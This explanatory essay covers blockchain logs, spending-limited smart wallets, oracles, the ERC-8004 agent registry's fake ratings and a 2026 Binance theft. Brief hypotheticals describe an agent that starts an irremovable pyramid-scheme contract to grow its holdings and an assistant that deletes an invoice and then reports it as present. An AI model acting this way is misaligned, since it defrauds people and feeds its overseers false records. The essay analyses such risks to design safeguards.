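| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Creating a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

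The hash chain did not detect changes to the last entry because no later entry contained its hash. Only the published fingerprints revealed a second version of the log (a split view).

The last row has the same weakness as Jan and colleagues' experiment. None of the systems without a blockchain sent its fingerprints to anyone outside, so they couldn't detect a second version. Witnesses would have given readers something to compare. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test any alternative to a blockchain and leave that comparison to future work.

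They argue that a public chain's one advantage over the alternatives is that the parties to a dispute don't have to agree beforehand on whom to trust. This is only partly true of their design, because a verifier has to know which contract and account belong to the operator. Otherwise, a dishonest operator could publish fingerprints of two logs from two accounts and later produce the more convenient one. The companies also have to agree on how to store and disclose the log entries, which aren't on the chain. If they settle all this in a legal contract, they could also name three witnesses there instead of relying on a public chain.

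### How long until a record is final

A record on a chain is final once nobody can replace it with a different version. On Bitcoin, two nodes sometimes create valid blocks at nearly the same time, which splits the chain into two branches. The nodes then keep whichever branch grows longer, so a transaction that was only in the other branch is no longer in the chain. The EDPB explains that users therefore usually wait for a few more blocks before treating a transaction as final.

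Bitcoin produces a block roughly every ten minutes, according to the blog post *Hyperledger Fabric Consensus Explained* (2019). A company that waits for the block containing its transaction and three more blocks would wait about 40 minutes. That is too slow for a gate, because the agent would have to wait that long before each step. If the agent acted sooner, the approval could disappear after the payment had gone through. The delay matters less for a log, since investigators usually need the record days or years later.

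Hyperledger Fabric doesn't have this delay. Fabric's *The Ordering Service* states that a block is final as soon as a peer has validated it and that the ledger can't split. This guarantee depends on the ordering nodes following the protocol, and in versions that tolerate only crashes, a malicious ordering node can break it.

### Permanent records and the right to erasure

An agent's log is likely to contain personal data. If the firm's assistant pays a freelancer, the entry may include a name, an amount and a bank account. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people can often have their data erased. But nobody can remove an entry from a blockchain unnoticed, just as with a Merkle tree, and every node on the blockchain also keeps a copy.

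The EDPB published draft guidelines on this conflict in April 2025 and adopted the final version on July 7, 2026. As a general rule, it advises organizations to keep personal data off blockchains, and it doesn't accept technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the law. For organizations that do use a blockchain, it favors a permissioned one, because responsibility for the data is clearer. It advises using a public chain only if the purpose requires public access.

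If an organization has to put something about a person on a chain, the guidelines discuss three ways to disguise it:

- Encryption: the organization stores encrypted data and deletes the key when the data has to go. The encrypted data still counts as personal data, and someone may eventually break the encryption.
- Keyed or salted hashes: the organization stores a hash made with a secret key or a long random value, and keeps the data elsewhere. The hash also counts as personal data. A plain hash is generally not enough on a public chain.
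- Commitments: the organization stores a value that fixes the data without revealing anything about it. With a suitable method, the value becomes useless to everyone once the organization deletes the data and the secret that links the two.

Even so, the EDPB advises against putting encrypted or hashed personal data on a blockchain, because requests to erase it are often hard to honor.

Besides the entry's contents, each transaction shows the public key that signed it, which is personal data if someone can reasonably link it to a person. If the firm's owner approves payments with a personal key, the chain could permanently record when the owner was at work. According to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026), the guidelines recommend storing no personal data on a chain unless a technical solution can guarantee the right retention period.

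Publishing one fingerprint per batch avoids most of these difficulties, because the operator can delete the entries and leave only 32 bytes on the chain. The operator still has to delete entries carefully. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry with its own key, which the recorder derives from a key for the whole batch. Deleting only the entry's key doesn't erase the entry, because the recorder can derive the key again. To erase the record of one freelancer's payment, the operator has to destroy or replace the batch's key, after saving any other entries it still needs. The researchers don't claim that this satisfies the GDPR.

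If a smart contract acting as a gate makes a decision that seriously affects someone, such as refusing a loan, the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may also apply. The EDPB says that the person must then be able to contest the decision and have a human intervene, even if the contract has already carried it out.

### Compared with a witnessed log

The three designs compare as follows:

| | Witnessed log | Fingerprints on a public chain | Contract on a permissioned chain |
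|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to be honest | enough of the chosen witnesses | those who control most of the chain's computing power or stake | whoever admits members, and more than two-thirds of the ordering nodes (with SmartBFT) |
| What the parties agree on first | the log and its witnesses | the chain, the contract and each operator's account | the members and the rules |
| Who receives the entries | the operator | the operator | the members, unless the designers hide them |
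| Can refuse an action | only if the service requires a logged entry | only if the service waits for a fingerprint | yes, if the service enforces the contract's decision |
| Can choose between two conflicting payments | only if everyone trusts the operator to choose | no | yes |

For most companies, a witnessed log serves the same purpose as a public blockchain used for logging. Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves say that a company's internal audits need only a hash chain and storage that nobody can overwrite. They add that two companies with an agreed auditor may do better with a public log or a timestamping service, because these are cheaper and simpler.

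A public chain is more useful when the parties can't agree on witnesses or fear the witnesses might disappear. Allen and colleagues report that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, although some other chains have failed repeatedly. A fingerprint on a chain that keeps running is still available after the company that published it closes, but it proves little unless someone also kept the log entries.

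Only the permissioned chain can settle which of two conflicting payments came first without leaving the decision to one company. Three travel companies whose agents spend from the same customer's budget might find this worth the cost of running at least four ordering nodes. The small firm wouldn't, because its payment company already keeps the balance and can refuse a payment that exceeds it.

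## What a blockchain can and cannot know about an agent

A permissioned chain can establish which of two payments came first because both are entries on the chain. It can also establish facts about anything else that exists only there, such as a cryptocurrency balance. When an agent spends from such a balance, the nodes can check the payment against a limit and reject it without outside information. They can't do this for a file, an email or a delivery of paper, because these exist outside the chain.

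### A wallet that refuses to overspend

A cryptocurrency wallet can be as simple as a private key, and whoever has the key can spend everything at the matching address. A smart wallet is a smart contract that holds the money and pays out only under its own rules. In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) counts smart wallets among the tools for "bounded autonomy", which means widening the range of actions people can safely delegate to agents rather than maximizing their freedom.

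Suppose the small firm's owner puts 5,000 dollars into such a contract in the form of a stablecoin, a token that is meant to stay worth one dollar. The owner's key can change the contract's rules. The assistant's key can only request payments, up to 500 dollars a day. The contract stores the limit L, the amount s that the assistant has already spent today, and the date. A payment of a dollars goes like this:

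1. The assistant signs a request that contains the payee, the amount and a number it has never used before, and sends it to the chain.
2. The contract checks the signature and refuses the request if it has seen the number before.
3. If the stored date is yesterday's or older, the contract updates it and sets s to zero.
4. The contract tests whether s + a ≤ L.
5. If so, it adds a to s and transfers the money. If not, it cancels the request, and the balance stays as it was.

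If the assistant pays Northside Paper 320 dollars in the morning, a request for another 250 fails because the total would be 570, which is over the 500-dollar limit. A request for 180 succeeds. Two copies of the assistant can't both spend the last 180, because the chain handles their requests in order. Unlike the agent in Jan and colleagues' system, the assistant can't bypass the contract, because its key can move the money only through the contract.

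The daily limit of 500 dollars still allows the assistant to pay a forged invoice for 400 dollars. A thief with the assistant's key can also take 500 dollars just before midnight and 500 more just after. But emptying the wallet would take ten daily payments, which gives the owner a chance to notice and cancel the assistant's key. A thief with the owner's key could simply raise the limit, so that key is a good one to split among several people.

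Agents can also pay by signing a separate authorization for each payment. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in x402, a protocol for small payments between programs. A server answers a request with its price, and the agent sends the request again with a signed authorization that fixes the payer, the recipient, the amount, a period of validity and a one-use number. A third party submits the authorization to the stablecoin's contract, which transfers the money. The third party can't change the recipient or use the authorization twice. But the authorization doesn't include a running total of what the agent has signed, so an agent with an ordinary wallet can keep signing until the wallet is empty.

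Some agents use an escrow contract, which holds a client's money while another agent does a job. The contract can verify that the client has paid and that the deadline has passed, because both facts are on the chain, but it can't verify the quality of the work. In the escrow that Xiong and colleagues describe, an evaluator may check the work before the contract pays the provider or refunds the client, and both sides then depend on the evaluator's judgment.

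### The file that the agent deleted

Suppose the firm keeps its invoices at an ordinary storage service, and every evening it has the assistant record on a blockchain which files are in the folder. One afternoon the assistant deletes invoice 17 by mistake, and that evening it records the invoice as still there.

The chain shows that someone with the assistant's key signed this report, roughly when they signed it, and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the file exists, even if a thousand nodes have copies of the report, because they all copied the same statement. Storing a hash of the invoice on the chain wouldn't help either if the assistant deleted the only copy of the invoice.

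The nodes can't check the folder themselves, because a smart contract has to give the same result on every node. Nodes that contacted the storage service a second apart could get different answers, and a node that joined next year and replayed the old transactions might find that the service had closed. So a person or program outside the chain, called an oracle, has to check the folder and submit the answer as a transaction. The nodes can't verify that answer, so anyone relying on it has to trust the oracle. This is known as the oracle problem.

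*Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (Caldarelli, 2025) reports that Bitcoin's early developers already regarded bringing in outside data as a kind of cheating. Caldarelli argues that the oracle problem has lasted because it concerns knowledge more than technology.

A false price from an oracle can weaken even a spending limit. If the assistant's wallet held ether, Ethereum's currency, the contract would need the price of ether to enforce a limit of 500 dollars. If the price were 2,000 dollars and an oracle reported 200, the contract would let the assistant spend 2.5 ether, worth 5,000 dollars. Many contracts reduce this risk by averaging prices over time. If the false price lasts for one minute of an hour, the hourly average is 1,970 dollars, and the error is small. But the average is also slow to reflect a real crash, and it doesn't help when an oracle reports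 the wrong price all day.

### Remedies and what they take on trust

Developers have tried several ways to make oracles more reliable. Applied to invoice 17, they would work as follows:

| Remedy | How it would work | What it still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Several reporters | Five programs look in the folder, and the contract accepts the majority's answer. | Most of the reporters are honest and independent. |
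| Reputation | The contract gives more weight to reporters with a good record. | The reporters earned their records honestly and still deserve them. |
| Staked deposits | Each reporter puts down money and loses it for a false report. | Someone can tell which reports are false. |
| Trusted hardware | A program in a hardware enclave asks the storage service, and the hardware signs the answer. | The chip, the program and the storage service are all sound. |
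| Zero-knowledge proofs | A reporter proves that it worked out its answer correctly, without revealing the data it used. | The data was true. |
| First-party oracle | The storage service itself signs a list of the files. | The storage service is honest and makes no mistakes. |

Caldarelli gives examples of how the first two fail. Orisi, an early Bitcoin system, used several reporters so that none could manipulate the result alone, but anonymous reporters can collude, or one person can pose as all of them. Augur and Witnet represented a reporter's reputation as tokens. Owners can sell such tokens, and thieves can steal them, as happened with Augur.

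Adding reporters helps most when many people can observe a fact independently, such as the price of ether, which dozens of exchanges publish. But reporters can only find out whether invoice 17 is in the folder by querying the storage service, and if its answer is wrong, five reporters will all repeat the same mistake.

Deposits work by making lies expensive. Suppose a reporter gains G from a lie, and someone exposes the lie with probability p, in which case the reporter loses both the gain and the deposit D. Lying then pays on average if

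(1 − p) × G > p × D

The deposit therefore has to be larger than G × (1 − p) / p. For a lie worth $10,000, a deposit of just over $10,000 is enough if half of all lies are detected. If only one in ten is detected, the deposit has to be more than $90,000. Somebody also has to decide which reports were lies, and if the other reporters vote on it, the result depends on whether most of them are honest.

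Hardware and zero-knowledge proofs can both verify what happens between the source and the chain. An enclave's signature can show that an answer really came from the storage service. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular AI model produced a given output from a given input, which would stop an agent's operator from secretly using a cheaper model. But if the input was an outdated list of files, the model can process it perfectly and still wrongly report that invoice 17 is there.

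The first-party oracle is the simplest remedy for the firm, because the storage service is the one party that knows. But the service's signature is just as convincing in an email as on a blockchain. Caldarelli makes a similar point about MIT's digital degree certificates, which people trust because of the university's signature rather than the blockchain that stores them.

Caldarelli also considers whether AI could solve the problem by spotting suspicious reports or reading many sources. An AI model might detect that the list of files still includes invoice 17 although the folder has become smaller. Such checks would make some lies harder, but the model also relies on information from others and can be mistaken or deceived. Caldarelli concludes that AI can add a useful filter to an oracle but can't replace trust in the sources.

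### A public registry of agents

Reputation matters most to agents that have never dealt with each other. ERC-8004 is a protocol that lets them look each other up on a blockchain without a central company. It was launched on Ethereum on January 29, 2026, and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. The design has three registries:

- The Identity Registry gives each agent a number. Its entry can point to a registration file, stored elsewhere, that describes the agent and lists the addresses where other programs can reach it.
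- The Reputation Registry stores ratings from the agent's clients.
- The Validation Registry is meant to store the results of independent checks on an agent's work.

Xiong and colleagues collected every event from the first two registries on all three chains up to May 13, 2026. They also downloaded the registration files and the documents attached to ratings, calculated the fees paid, and looked for related x402 payments. They couldn't study the Validation Registry because they found no working version of it on the main networks.

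The registries held 173,473 agents, but most entries were little more than reserved numbers:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No registration file given | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |

The last row is roughly 12,000 agents, or 7% of the total. Xiong and colleagues' summary describes these agents as having a "live" service, but the detailed count includes agents whose files only declare one. The number of agents that would have answered a request may be lower.

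Many entries came from a few sources. On Ethereum, 446 transactions registered 15,607 agents in batches, almost half of the chain's total. Across the three chains, the 98,702 agents with a usable description had only 14,530 different texts among them. This can be innocent, because some platforms register agents for their customers and then hand over the identities, and it is legitimate to reserve an identity before the agent is ready. But the registry doesn't mark which entries are placeholders, so the number of registrations shows very little about how many agents exist.

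### Ratings that cost less than a cent

Anyone except an agent's owner or authorized operators can rate the agent, and they don't have to show that they have used it. Depending on the chain, 98.7% to 100% of ratings came with no evidence of a payment or a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent a stablecoin payment of the kind x402 uses. Some of the others may have honestly rated free services, but nobody can tell from the chain whether they did.

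The registry's contract can average the ratings, and a single rating can move that average to almost any value, because the contract accepts numbers with up to 38 zeros. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, the rating that changes the average to t is

v = (n + 1) × t − n × m

If an agent has nine ratings that average 95, a tenth rating of −355 lowers the average to 50. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one more rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

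Restricting ratings to the range from 0 to 100 would help less than one might expect. Someone who wants to raise the average to t then needs about

k = n × (t − m) / (100 − t)

perfect ratings, rounded up. An agent with four ratings that average 80 needs four more to reach 90. For ratings on this kind of scale, the median agent on each chain needed just one.

The median fee for a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base. The agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace had received a median of 70 cents, about 259 times the cost of one fake rating there. With sums this small, few people have much to gain from faking a reputation yet, but the fee wouldn't rise if the payments did.

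The averages can be meaningless even when nobody cheats, because reviewers used the same field for scores out of 5, scores out of 100, yes-or-no answers, response times and income in dollars.

The researchers also looked for Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many. A new address needs some of the chain's currency to pay fees, so somebody has to send it the first coins. Xiong and colleagues traced those first transfers and flagged reviewers whose money led back to the same source:

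| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

A shared source of money is good reason for suspicion but not proof, since a platform could pay the first fees for many separate customers. That explanation is less likely for the largest groups, because they moved through long lists of agents and gave them similar scores with the same labels. On Base, one reviewer rated a single agent 1,181 times. The percentage for BNB Smart Chain is less striking, but the 45 addresses it represents produced nearly all the ratings on that chain.

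The protocol's designers warn about fake reviewers in their specification and never presented the plain average as a measure of trust. They expect other services to select the reviewers and calculate better scores. Xiong and colleagues accept this but found that the services for judging reviewers didn't exist yet, so an agent that consulted the registry in May had little besides the plain average to rely on.

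### Repairing the registry

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes:

1. Define one test for whether an agent is live, and hide those that fail it.
2. Give each type of rating a fixed unit and range.
3. Replace the average with a median or another method that resists extreme values, and limit how much one reviewer can contribute.
4. Require evidence of a payment or a task, or at least mark the ratings that have it.
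5. Make influence more expensive when more money depends on the score, for example with deposits that dishonest reviewers lose.
6. Group reviewers by who funded them, and limit the influence of each group.

They haven't built or tested these changes, and some would fail on their own. A median resists manipulation only while fewer than half the ratings are fake, and on Base more than nine in ten came from flagged reviewers. An owner can also easily produce evidence of payment by paying the agent from a second wallet, losing only the fees. Combining the changes would make cheating more expensive, because the owner would need many wallets with separate sources of money and a real payment from each.

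The Validation Registry is supposed to provide stronger evidence. Its validators could stake a deposit and repeat an agent's work, use trusted hardware, or check a zero-knowledge proof that a model ran correctly. These are the same remedies as for oracles, and they depend on the same kinds of trust.

### Mistakes that nobody can reverse

A chain's control over its own money also has a cost, because nobody else may be able to correct what an agent does with it. Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that cryptocurrency lets agents do harm in ways that bank accounts don't. They describe three:

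- Autonomy: a bank can freeze an account or reverse a transfer, but a public chain has no operator who can do this. If an agent sends money to the wrong address, the money stays there. If it publishes a harmful contract, the contract can go on finding victims after someone has switched the agent off.
- Anonymity: an address doesn't show who owns it, so investigators may not be able to tell which agent caused some harm, or whether an agent was involved at all.
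- Automaticity: a contract can pay a stranger as soon as a condition is met. An agent could hire people who have no reason to trust it and may not know that it is an agent.

Their running example is an agent that is told to increase its holdings and does so by starting a pyramid scheme in a smart contract. Nobody can remove the contract, the victims may never learn who wrote it, and the income could pay for the agent's next project.

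Marino and Juels discuss several replies to their own argument. People usually need an exchange to turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money, and exchanges can identify customers and stop transfers. The public record helps investigators follow the money. Some contracts include a way to shut them down, and Ethereum has undone transactions at least once. Better training may also make agents safe enough that the danger stays small.

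The reply about exchanges is stronger than the one about undoing transactions, because a firm can't count on reversing an ordinary bad payment. The oracle problem also weakens the argument about automatic payment. A contract can pay automatically for something that happens on the chain, but for a job in the physical world it needs someone to report that the job is done, and the agent and the stranger both have to trust that reporter.

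This position paper contains no measurements. The best evidence of scale comes from Xiong and colleagues, whose data suggests that few registered agents offer a service and that most of those with traceable payments earn very little. Large-scale harm through this registry is therefore unlikely for now, but agents can use a blockchain without registering anywhere.

Marino and Juels recommend spending limits, approval by several key holders, ways to switch off contracts that agents create, and tests of what an agent would do with cryptocurrency before it gets any. They point out that many of these safeguards have to be in place before the agent has access. A spending limit, for example, covers only the money inside the wallet contract. An agent can create a new address without anyone's permission, and the limit doesn't apply to money it has moved there. The small firm's owner could prevent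 this by having the contract pay only addresses on a list that the owner controls.

### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.36 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, across ten blockchains. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* (2026) calls it the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency, says the evidence points to a compromise of the systems that signed payments from Binance's internet-connected wallets. If so, the transfers carried valid signatures, and the blockchains processed them like any others.

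Most of the money left within about 20 minutes, according to Associated Press' *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026). The first large freezes came later. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), which relies on TRM Labs' figures, reports that 37 minutes after the main transfers, the stablecoin issuer Tether froze $971 million. Three minutes later, another issuer, Circle, froze $823 million. They could do this because their tokens' contracts let the issuer block an address. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer to block an address, and the thieves still held about $2.4 billion in them.

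The total frozen later rose to about $2.7 billion by TRM Labs' count and roughly $3 billion by Binance's, both less than half of what the thieves took. Freezing the money also doesn't return it. Binance told CBS News that it was working with the police, token issuers and tracing companies to recover more (*How hard is it to recover the $6.3 billion hackers stole*, 2026).

The public record did help investigators. TRM Labs named a North Korean hacking group on the day of the theft, and the FBI did the same within days. But the FBI couldn't stop the transfers itself. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the agency published a list of the thieves' addresses and urged exchanges and other companies to block them. By then, the thieves had spent days moving the money through thousands of apparently automated transactions, all on public ledgers.

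The same would apply to an agent with an unrestricted wallet key, whether it made a mistake, fell for a forged invoice or lost the key to a thief. A spending limit in the wallet contract can block a transfer before the money leaves. Once the money has left, the firm's best hope is that it was in a token the issuer can freeze and that someone notices in time. Using such a token also means trusting the issuer not to freeze the firm's own money by mistake.
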